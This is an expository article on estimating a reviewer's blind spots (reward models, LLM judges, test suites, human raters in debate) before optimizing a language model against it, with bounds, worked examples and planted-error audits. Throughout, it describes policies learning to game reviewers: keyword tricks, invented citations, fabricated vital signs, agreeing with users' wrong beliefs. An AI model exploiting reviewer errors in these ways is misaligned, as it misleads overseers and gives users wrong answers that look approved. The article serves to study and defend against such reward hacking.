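# Estimating a Reviewer's Blind Spots Before Optimizing Against That Reviewer

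## Reviewers, blind spots and optimization

A large language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then improve it using judgments of its own outputs. The model answers many prompts, something scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whatever assigns the scores is the *reviewer*, and the model being trained is the *policy*. If the reviewer regularly accepts some kind of bad answer, training rewards that kind along with the good ones, and the policy may end up producing much more of it. An audit of the reviewer is an attempt to find such mistakes before training amplifies them.

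### Four kinds of reviewer, three quantities

The simplest reviewer is a person, who reads an answer and approves it, or reads two and picks the better one. People are slow and expensive, so developers usually put a cheaper substitute into the training loop. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which developers collect human feedback on a model's outputs, fit a second model that imitates the feedback, and then optimize the original model (the policy) against the second. The second model, called a *reward model*, learns from human preferences to give an answer a numerical score. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common type predicts the probability that a text was close to the preferred one in its training comparisons.

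An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. It needs no preference data of its own. A *test suite* is a program that runs generated code on fixed inputs or compares the last line of a mathematical solution with an answer key.

True quality, the human verdict and the score used in training are easy to confuse, whichever reviewer a developer picks. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol, and reports that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. Suppose an answer to a medical question cites three studies. Its true quality depends on whether the studies exist and support the advice. The human verdict is what a rater concludes after a few minutes with three plausible references. The training score is the number a reward model assigns after learning from thousands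 of such raters.

The rater may miss a fault, or the reward model may imitate the rater badly. An auditor who compares the reward model only with fresh human ratings will find only the second kind of error. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that reward models reflect human approval, not human benefit. Since nobody observes true quality directly, an auditor needs a *reference standard* (or gold label), the best available measure of it, such as ratings from experts without a time limit or results from a much larger set of tests.

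### False positives, false negatives and blind spots

A reviewer commits a *false positive* when it accepts a bad output and a *false negative* when it rejects a good one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer accepts. It differs from the share of accepted outputs that are bad, which also depends on how many of the outputs are bad. If the policy gets one answer in a hundred right, a reviewer with a false-positive rate of only 5% will accept about five bad answers for every good one.

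Some reviewers err more often by accepting wrong answers, others by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of automatic reviewers and their errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, mostly correct answers in unexpected notation. An LLM judge on the same set produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Code tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can still pass a handful of tests. But the kind of reviewer does not determine which error is more common. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

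A reviewer's false positives are worse than its false negatives because they reward bad behavior. False negatives withhold reward from good behavior, and the policy can often find a way around them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that rejected every answer in English, and one of their models learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

How much worse depends on whether the error is random or systematic. Egashira and colleagues define a random error as one that is independent of the question and the answer once the true verdict is fixed. A systematic error depends on some property of the output, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it can't learn to trigger random errors, which largely cancel over thousands of updates. Test suites provide an example of systematic error. Zhang (2026) points out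 in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a suite that misses a bug misses it on every attempt, so the same wrong program earns the same reward each time.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic reviewer errors by training small models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately flawed reviewers. Moderate random error slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. When the reviewer instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a faultless reviewer, according to figures given by Gupta and Joshi. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. A reviewer that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer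 had a lower initial false-positive rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. These were hand-made errors on an easy task, so the effect sizes should not be carried over to other settings, but policies can learn to exploit systematic reviewer errors in those settings too.

A *blind spot* is a describable class of outputs on which a reviewer makes systematic errors. The term comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a subset of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the classifier performs significantly worse.

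### Two ways of optimizing against a reviewer

*Best-of-n selection* leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reviewer scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer.

Random errors in a reviewer's verdicts do harm because each extra sample is another chance for the reviewer to accept a wrong answer. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test of this on 512 school mathematics questions with 32 sampled answers each. A perfect reviewer picked a correct answer for 77.2% of the questions, which were all the questions with at least one correct sample. The figure fell to 53.1% when 10% of verdicts were flipped at random, and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. A reviewer that scored only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, no better than picking at random.

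The risk is greatest on hard questions, where good answers are scarce. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted its answer, then had human experts re-examine accepted answers. The experts found that 28% of these answers were wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight.

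*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out one round of a widely used variant, GRPO:

1. The policy produces a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The reviewer scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

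The next round then samples from the altered policy. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection. A type of answer spreads if it scores above the current average and becomes rarer if it scores below, whatever its true quality. A type that the policy never produces cannot spread, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Both procedures replace one population of outputs with another. The *starting distribution* is what the policy produces before anyone optimizes it against the reviewer, and the *optimized distribution* is what it produces afterwards, or what selection picks out. Before training, an auditor can sample only the starting distribution, because the optimized distribution does not exist yet.

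### What a blind-spot map records

A *blind-spot map* lists a reviewer's known blind spots and the measured error rate for each. To be useful before training, each entry should also give the class of output, the direction of the error, how often the policy produces that class, and the reference standard used to measure the error rate.

The class needs a description that would let another auditor collect new examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives an example from image recognition: learning that a model has 35% accuracy on all pictures of tennis rackets without people is much more informative than learning that it has 30% accuracy on some particular set of twenty images. A developer can tell from the description which kind of image the model needs to handle better.

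An estimate of a reviewer's blind spots should also cover the policy's habits, because a loophole that the policy never tries earns no reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied LLM judges that accept absurdities such as a lone "{" as a correct solution. They calculated each flaw's *exposure* by multiplying the policy's *propensity*, the rate at which it produces the flaw before training, by the judge's false-positive rate for that flaw. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the first flaw to rise sharply was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. However, they had to plant the flaws in the policy beforehand. Without planting, the policy produced such strings in 19 of 174,760 answers, and its training runs showed no exploitation.

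The reference standard is the entry most easily left out, and it can change the result severalfold. When Rao and colleagues had a language model re-examine the accepted answers, it marked 6.7% to 12.6% of them wrong, whereas human experts had marked 28% to 49% wrong. A stricter automatic standard can instead count correct answers as wrong. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests but failed a much larger set. Only about half were wrong, and the rest had failed because of faults or quirks in the larger set.

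### A small example

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones. It cannot look up sources, so it accepts every answer that contains an invented citation. The questions are hard, and of 1,000 answers from the starting policy, 100 are correct, 880 are wrong in ordinary ways, and 20 are wrong and contain an invented citation.

The reviewer judges about 93% of these 1,000 answers correctly, which would look good in a report. It accepts 95 of the correct answers, 44 of the ordinary wrong ones and all 20 with invented citations, for a total of 159. Answers with invented citations make up 2% of what the policy wrote but 12.6% of what the reviewer accepted.

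Now take the best of n. If the reviewer only says yes or no, and the user gets a random accepted answer, a formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct one:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here a is the chance that a single answer is both correct and accepted (0.095), and s is the chance that it is accepted (0.159). More samples raise the chance that the user receives a correct answer, up to a ceiling of a/s, or 60%. At n = 16, the user receives an invented citation 11.8% of the time. This rate is higher if the reviewer gives graded scores and ranks invented citations above everything else. One such answer among the n is then enough to be selected, so the user receives an invented citation with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 27.6% at n = 16 and 72.6% at n = 64.

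For reinforcement learning, imagine a simplified version in which each round keeps only the accepted answers and trains the policy to reproduce their mix.

| Round | Accepted by the reviewer | Truly correct | With an invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 59.7% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 81.0% | 18.9% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

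For the first three rounds, training nearly eliminates ordinary wrong answers and makes correct ones more common. After that, almost all the remaining answers are either correct ones, which the reviewer accepts 95% of the time, or ones with invented citations, which it always accepts. Further training therefore favors the invented citations, and the reviewer's score rises slowly while true quality falls. This stage is called *overoptimization*.

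A second reviewer has the same error rates on the starting distribution, but its false positives are spread randomly over all wrong answers. Like the first, it accepts 64 of the 900 wrong answers. The policies trained against the two reviewers are equally good after one round, but by the third round the one trained against the second reviewer is more than 99% correct, and it stays there. Measuring only overall error rates before training could not have distinguished the two reviewers.

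The example is exaggerated, but real models show a related pattern. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, and that a scoring model given only surface features of citations preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time. Naboulsi calls it possible but unproven that reward caused the rise, since plain instruction-following could produce the same pattern. Real LLM judges are also less uniform than the imaginary reviewer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied four judges that had no access to the cited sources. On the larger of two datasets, all four favored answers with more varied citations, and more strongly than human raters did, but two of them marked answers down for having more citations in total.

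### Measuring before training

Auditors have four main ways of finding blind spots in advance. They can plant an error in an output and see whether the reviewer catches it. They can look for outputs on which reviewers disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong by any single standard. They can build a counterfactual pair, which is two answers to one prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to add one or two fake citations to an answer without changing its claim. Finally, they can run an adversarial search for bad outputs that the reviewer scores highly.

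All four measure the reviewer on outputs that exist before training, but training changes the outputs, so the measurements may not hold afterward. Gupta and Joshi note that almost every error rate in their survey comes from a fixed set of outputs, and they recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. The few direct comparisons disagree. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where the reviewer accepted near misses, the false-positive rate climbed to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, so the initial rate was useless as a forecast. Zhang studied the natural gaps in a real test suite and found that a small audit before training predicted quite well which tasks would leak reward (a rank correlation of 0.80), and that the leak did not grow over 400 steps. One likely reason for the difference is that the near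 misses shared a feature the policy could learn, while the wrong programs in Zhang's study mostly did not. In the largest group of those programs, all 55 were different.

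## Theory of how selection magnifies a reviewer's errors

Suppose an auditor samples 3,000 outputs from the starting policy, checks the reviewer's verdict on each against a reference standard, and finds no bad output that the reviewer accepted. The reviewer may have no blind spots, or the sample may have missed one. Elementary probability shows how large a blind spot the sample could plausibly have missed, and how large it could become once someone optimizes against the reviewer.

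### What a clean audit rules out

Call an output a failure if it is bad and the reviewer accepts it, and let p be the share of the policy's outputs that are failures. The chance that N independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean samples, the bound is 0.1%. To lower it to one in a million, the auditor needs three million clean samples, each with a label from the reference standard.

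The rate p is the share of all outputs that are failures, so it corresponds to exposure, not the false-positive rate. If only 300 of the 3,000 outputs were bad, the reviewer had 300 chances to accept a bad one, and the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 1%. The rule also holds only if the reference standard is correct. If the experts who supply the labels miss the same invented citations as the reviewer, clean samples can't limit how common those citations are, however many samples there are.

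The bound also holds only for the distribution the auditor sampled. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a distribution of output pairs for this reason, and warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's.

### What best-of-n can do with the remainder

Let ε be the probability that one output from the starting policy falls in a blind spot. All n candidates avoid it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so at least one falls in it with probability

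1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, the most that 3,000 clean samples allow, it is 1.6% for best-of-16, 9.5% for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-1,000.

For best-of-3,000, the chance that the draws include a blind-spot answer is 95%. This matches the audit's confidence level because the rule of three gives the failure rate at which N draws contain a failure 95% of the time, and best-of-N makes N fresh draws. An audit therefore has to be much larger than the selection it is meant to cover. To keep the chance of a blind-spot answer under best-of-n below a small δ, the auditor needs roughly 3n/δ clean samples, or 300,000 for best-of-1,000 and a 1% chance.

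The 63% is the highest rate the audit allows, not a forecast. An auditor who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after 3,000 clean samples, estimate a chance of about 25% that the next 1,000 include a failure. The formula also assumes that failures are equally likely on every prompt. If the same 0.1% comes entirely from 1% of prompts, and a tenth of the answers to each of those are failures, the overall failure rate under best-of-1,000 is only 1%, because the other prompts never produce a failure, but the affected prompts produce one almost every time.

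The effect of extra attempts also depends on how the reviewer ranks failures. With a test suite that only passes or fails programs, they lead to the accuracy ceiling a/s from the earlier example rather than to near-certain failure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this ceiling holds for any computing budget, because resampling doesn't lower the chance of a false positive. When wrong answers are penalized, the paper finds, the best number of attempts is often below ten. It also finds that a model's false-positive rate on two sets of programming problems was strongly correlated with its accuracy on a single attempt. A false-positive rate measured on one policy's outputs may therefore be wrong for another policy facing the same tests.

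### KL divergence and the bound for training

Reinforcement learning has no n to put into the formula. A more general measure of optimization is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the trained policy P and the starting policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Each term in the sum contains the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made the output x, and the sum averages these logarithms over the trained policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training eliminates outputs that held half of the probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the KL is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL from the reward during training to keep the policy in the region where they trust the reward model.

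Researchers long took the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original model to be ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers. Even always selecting the better one gives a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n rises.

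The blind spot's share is ε before training and q afterwards. A bound on q follows from the KL divergence in three steps.

1. Sort all outputs into two bins, the blind spot and everything else. Merging outputs into bins can never increase the KL, a fact that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. So q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL.
2. The part q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) never falls below −ln 2, and the part −(1 − q) ln(1 − ε) is never negative. The left side is therefore at least q ln(1/ε) − ln 2.
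3. Rearranging gives the bound:

P(blind spot after training) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/ε)

This is the simplest case of an inequality that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) proves for many pairs of distributions at once. For ε = 0.1% and 5.9 nats, it allows a share of up to 96%. Solving the inequality in step 1 exactly lowers that limit to about 90%. Best-of-1,000, with at most the same KL, reaches only 63%, because some of its KL comes from choosing among ordinary answers.

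A blind spot can become certain once the KL reaches ln(1/ε). A policy gets there by producing only blind-spot answers, in their original proportions. If those answers began at one in a million, each is now a million times likelier, and the KL is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Smaller shares cost much less, as the exact version of the inequality shows:

| Blind spot's share before training | Clean samples needed for that upper bound | Least KL for a 10% share | Least KL for a 50% share | Least KL for a 100% share |
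|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.4 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.1 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.7 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

From each row to the next, the auditor's work grows a thousandfold, but the optimization needed to hit the blind spot with certainty grows by only 6.9 nats. Random sampling alone is therefore a poor way to certify a reviewer against heavy optimization.

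### Why these are worst cases

Both bounds assume that the reviewer and the prompts stay the same throughout training. They describe an optimizer that only makes blind-spot answers more frequent, whereas real training also changes other behavior. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales, where β grows as the penalty weakens. If blind-spot answers score higher than all others by a margin γ, training multiplies their odds by e^(βγ). A blind spot that starts at one in a million outputs reaches half of all outputs when βγ is about 13.8. If blind-spot answers score no higher than good ones, training never makes them more common relative to good ones. An auditor who measures the margin can therefore predict the blind spot's growth better than one who knows only its initial rate.

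That ideal policy also requires a complete search. A training run that draws 100,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of producing one from a one-in-a-million class, unless the class becomes more common for some other reason. Lyu and colleagues' exposure score accounts for this by including propensity.

Some blind spots are too rare to reach in practice. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting policy. Producing that string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting policy and raise the average reward by under 0.03. However, the string may belong to a class of similar strings with a much higher total probability, and the bound depends on the probability of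 the whole class.

### When low average error limits the harm

Audits often report a reviewer's average error rather than a count of failures. Whether a low average makes a reviewer safe to optimize against depends on what "safe" requires. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets the strictest standard. Under its definition, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, so long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't.

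The second proxy becomes hackable when policies can be random. If one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, the proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, while their true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be constant. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not remove this limit. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

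Language models are stochastic, so by this standard almost any learned reward is hackable. But the definition doesn't account for how large the disagreement is or whether training would ever reach it, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive and define hacking relative to the base policy instead. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. In one of their simulations, autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But the optimized cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars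 on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a sample of ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem.

How much a low average error helps depends on *coverage*, roughly how well the starting distribution represents the outputs that matter after optimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reviewer's error as the mean squared gap between its score and the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. They measure coverage by C, the ratio of an answer's probability under a good comparison policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the comparison policy's answers. A large C means poor coverage. They prove that every selection method has cases where its result falls short of the comparison policy by at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error).

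By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reviewer's average error on a new policy's outputs is at most √C times its root-mean-square error on the old ones, with C now computed for the new policy. Best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times likelier, so C is at most n. For example, a reviewer that gives scores from 0 to 1 and is wrong by a full point on 0.1% of outputs and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of about 0.03. After best-of-10, its average error can be at most 0.1, which many developers could accept. After best-of-1,000, the limit is 1, which is already the largest error possible on that scale.

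Meanwhile, the reviewer's scores for the selected answers keep rising. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) summarizes earlier results showing that best-of-n beats a single sample with probability n/(n + 1) by the reviewer's scores, but that its shortfall in true reward can grow with √n. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n degrades once n passes a threshold, and offer a modified selection rule that avoids this.

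If every possible output had a starting probability of at least m, any blind spot would too, so an error rate below m would mean that the reviewer had no blind spots. Text has far too many possible outputs for this to be useful in practice.

A developer can limit the harm by restricting how far the policy moves, but the choice of measure matters. KL depends on the logarithm of how much likelier an output becomes, so it charges little for making very rare outputs common. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) depends on the ratio itself. Raising a blind spot from one in a million to 10% takes only 1.1 nats of KL, but a χ² of nearly 10,000. For a proxy with correlation r to the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

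true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

where each gain is in standard deviations under the base policy. At r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. At a χ² of 10,000 it would have to rise by about 44.

The χ² penalty had only a small practical advantage over the KL penalty in a language model experiment that used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and unrestricted training lowered the score to 9.16. The best χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

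Kwa and colleagues identify a case in which even a tiny KL budget does not make the proxy useful. They split the reviewer's score into true quality plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls off more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL. It writes ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very occasionally, one with an enormous score. This is consistent with the bound on a blind spot's share, because the share stays tiny, but the average score no longer indicates quality, which may be no better than before training.

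If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead makes true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors satisfy the independence assumption. A reviewer with a bounded score, such as a test suite or a judge that grades from 1 to 10, cannot have heavy tails in this sense, but it can still have blind spots.

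### When the reviewer is a person in a debate

Average error raises a similar problem for human reviewers in *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI debaters argue opposite sides and break the question into smaller ones, and a person answers only the small questions at the end of the argument. As in training, the danger comes from the person's systematic mistakes, because a debater can learn to steer the argument toward them.

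In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed that a safety argument could assume the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, without assuming which ones. Under their modified debate rules, the debater who attacks a claim may replace the person's answers on any chosen set of questions that covers no more than ε of the distribution. If both debaters had unlimited ability, the defender would win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size. Nobody has to find the person's actual errors, because the attacker has an incentive to use the most damaging ones.

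The proposal depends on which distribution ε refers to. It could be the natural distribution, the questions that people ordinarily get, or the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters actually bring to the person. The debaters may concentrate on strange questions that make up less than ε of the natural distribution, and a person who is right about nearly all natural questions could be wrong about most of these. The induced distribution has the advantage that anyone can sample it, but only after the debaters have been trained.

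A full list of overruled questions would be too long to write down, so the researchers suggest using a frozen copy of the attacking debater to determine, for each question, whether to overrule the human. An auditor could sample questions to check that the copy doesn't overrule the human too often. The copy would have to work out its strategy for the whole debate in advance, and the researchers leave open how it could do that.

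One objection to the assumption is that nobody can check ε where there are no true answers to compare with. One reply is that experts with plenty of time can sometimes give better answers than the ordinary reviewer. If they re-answer a sample of questions, their disagreements with the reviewer give an estimate of ε, provided the distribution is known. This is the reference standard again, and it fails wherever the experts share the reviewer's mistake. The other reply is to set ε by what the system can tolerate, raising it until debate stops making progress and then lowering it a little. That gives the most protection the method can provide, but it is not evidence that human error stays within the limit.

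Another objection is that some true claims may have no argument robust enough to win. Suppose the question is whether a particular program ever halts, and ε is a share of all possible programs. An attacker who sees the question first could overrule every answer relevant to it and stay well within that limit. A small ε would then block true conclusions along with false ones.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer labels

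An auditor can learn more from a small sample by recording how close each case came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model responds to each query with a specified bad behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that never produced the behavior in a few attempts may still have a probability of one in ten thousand. They transform each probability p into −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given transformed value falls along a nearly straight line at the high end. They fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extend it to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

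In tests that used 100 to 1,000 sampled queries to forecast the worst query's risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous error in a safety audit, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

The method assumes that the small sample and the large set come from the same distribution. Best-of-n fits this assumption fairly well, since all its candidates come from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning violates it, because each update changes the probabilities that the method extrapolates. The auditor must also name the behavior in advance and have a way to recognize it, so the method can estimate how rare a known flaw is but cannot discover an unknown one. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at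 most three orders of magnitude.

Another approach is to collect labels on the outputs that optimization is likely to favor. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that overrates K distinct bad outputs, which the starting policy produces with combined probability ε. The judge's mean squared error on that policy's outputs is proportional to ε, so it looks accurate when ε is small. If each label corrects the judge only on the exact output labeled, fixing it takes on the order of (K/ε) log K samples from the starting policy. The best possible choice of samples reduces this by a factor of 1/ε, to about K log K.

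Their method, *envelope sampling*, comes close to that best choice. It takes the policy produced by optimizing against the uncorrected judge and shifts some weight toward that policy's less likely outputs. They tested it on trivia questions where the user said they believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% afterwards. With 256 labels on samples from the starting policy, the rate was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% using the same number of labels on envelope samples. Labeling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting policy, a ratio close to 1/ε. These results were calculated over two possible answers per question, without a training run, so they isolate the effect of sampling.

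They also trained a small model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded completeness and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. They rewrote the judge's instructions using only eight labeled notes, with a stronger language model instead of physicians as the reference standard. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the starting policy, and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Eight labels could be enough because a rewritten instruction applies to every note, while each correction in the theorem applies to only one output.

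Envelope sampling's guarantee assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's score. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually impossible to verify. The method also needs a model already optimized against the flawed judge, or a good approximation of one. A developer can use that model as a pilot and label its outputs before the real training run, but an auditor with access only to the reviewer cannot.

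## Experiments with planted errors

If 2% of a policy's answers contain an invented citation, an auditor would have to check about 2,500 randomly sampled answers to collect 50 examples. The auditor could instead add an invented citation to each of 50 sound answers. Because the auditor knows where these *planted errors* are, the share that the reviewer misses estimates its false-positive rate for invented citations.

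### The design, step by step

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used the full design to test twelve AI systems that review scientific papers:

1. **Choose the error types.** They used misreported citations, wrong numbers, faulty mathematics and general inconsistencies, each at three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error was a second decimal place that differed between the abstract and the body. A blatant one was a set of percentages that summed to more than 100.
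2. **Insert the errors into otherwise good work.** They took 15 recent astrophysics preprints and 15 on machine learning. A language model proposed each edit, and an automatic check accepted or rejected it.
3. **Hide them among untouched items.** Each paper became one clean copy and three altered copies with up to four errors each, 357 errors in all.
4. **Count catches by type.** Three language models from different companies compared each review with the list of planted errors and voted on which ones it had caught.
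5. **Count false alarms on the clean items.** A preprint that nobody has altered may still contain mistakes, so a complaint about a clean copy can be correct. Language models judged some of these complaints, and Python code and computer algebra settled the numerical and mathematical ones.

In studies of error detection, "false positive" usually means a false alarm, because a positive is an error found. When the reward is a reviewer's approval, a missed error is the false positive and a false alarm is the false negative.

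If a test contains only damaged items, a reviewer that objects to everything gets a perfect score. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested LLM judges on 1,884 answers that they had damaged in 22 different ways and 516 that they had changed harmlessly, for instance by paraphrasing. Among the judges that also received a correct answer for comparison, Llama 3 70B did best on the damaged answers, giving full marks to at most 5% of them in each of four task groups. But it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmlessly changed answers, so it was strict with nearly everything. Harmless changes also show whether a judge reacts to traces of editing, such as an odd phrase, instead of to the error, which untouched copies cannot show.

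Catching every planted error is weaker evidence of a low miss rate when fewer errors are planted. Zubeldia and colleagues had at most 15 errors for each combination of type and severity in each field. A reviewer that caught all 15 could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%, by the same calculation as for clean samples.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Software testers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. Suppose a tester plants S errors, and the reviewers find s of them along with n natural errors. Their catch rate on the planted errors is s/S. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, the n they found are that fraction of the natural total N:

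n ≈ N × s/S, so N ≈ n × S/s

With 30 of 50 planted errors found, the estimated catch rate is 60%. At that rate, the 12 natural errors found imply that the program had about 20, of which about 8 remain unseen. Finding 30 of 50 is consistent with true catch rates from about 46% to 74%, so the natural total could plausibly be between 16 and 26, even before allowing for chance in how many natural errors were found.

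The same calculation can also estimate the policy's propensity to make this kind of error, which planting alone cannot reveal. Suppose the 12 natural errors came from 1,000 answers by the starting policy, with no more than one error per answer. The policy then makes this kind of error in about 2% of its answers, and the reviewer misses 40% of such errors, so the policy's exposure is 0.8%, or 8 unseen errors per 1,000 answers. The auditor needs the reference standard only for the answers that the reviewer flagged.

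This estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, the 12 natural errors they found imply a total of 40, with 28 unseen instead of 8.

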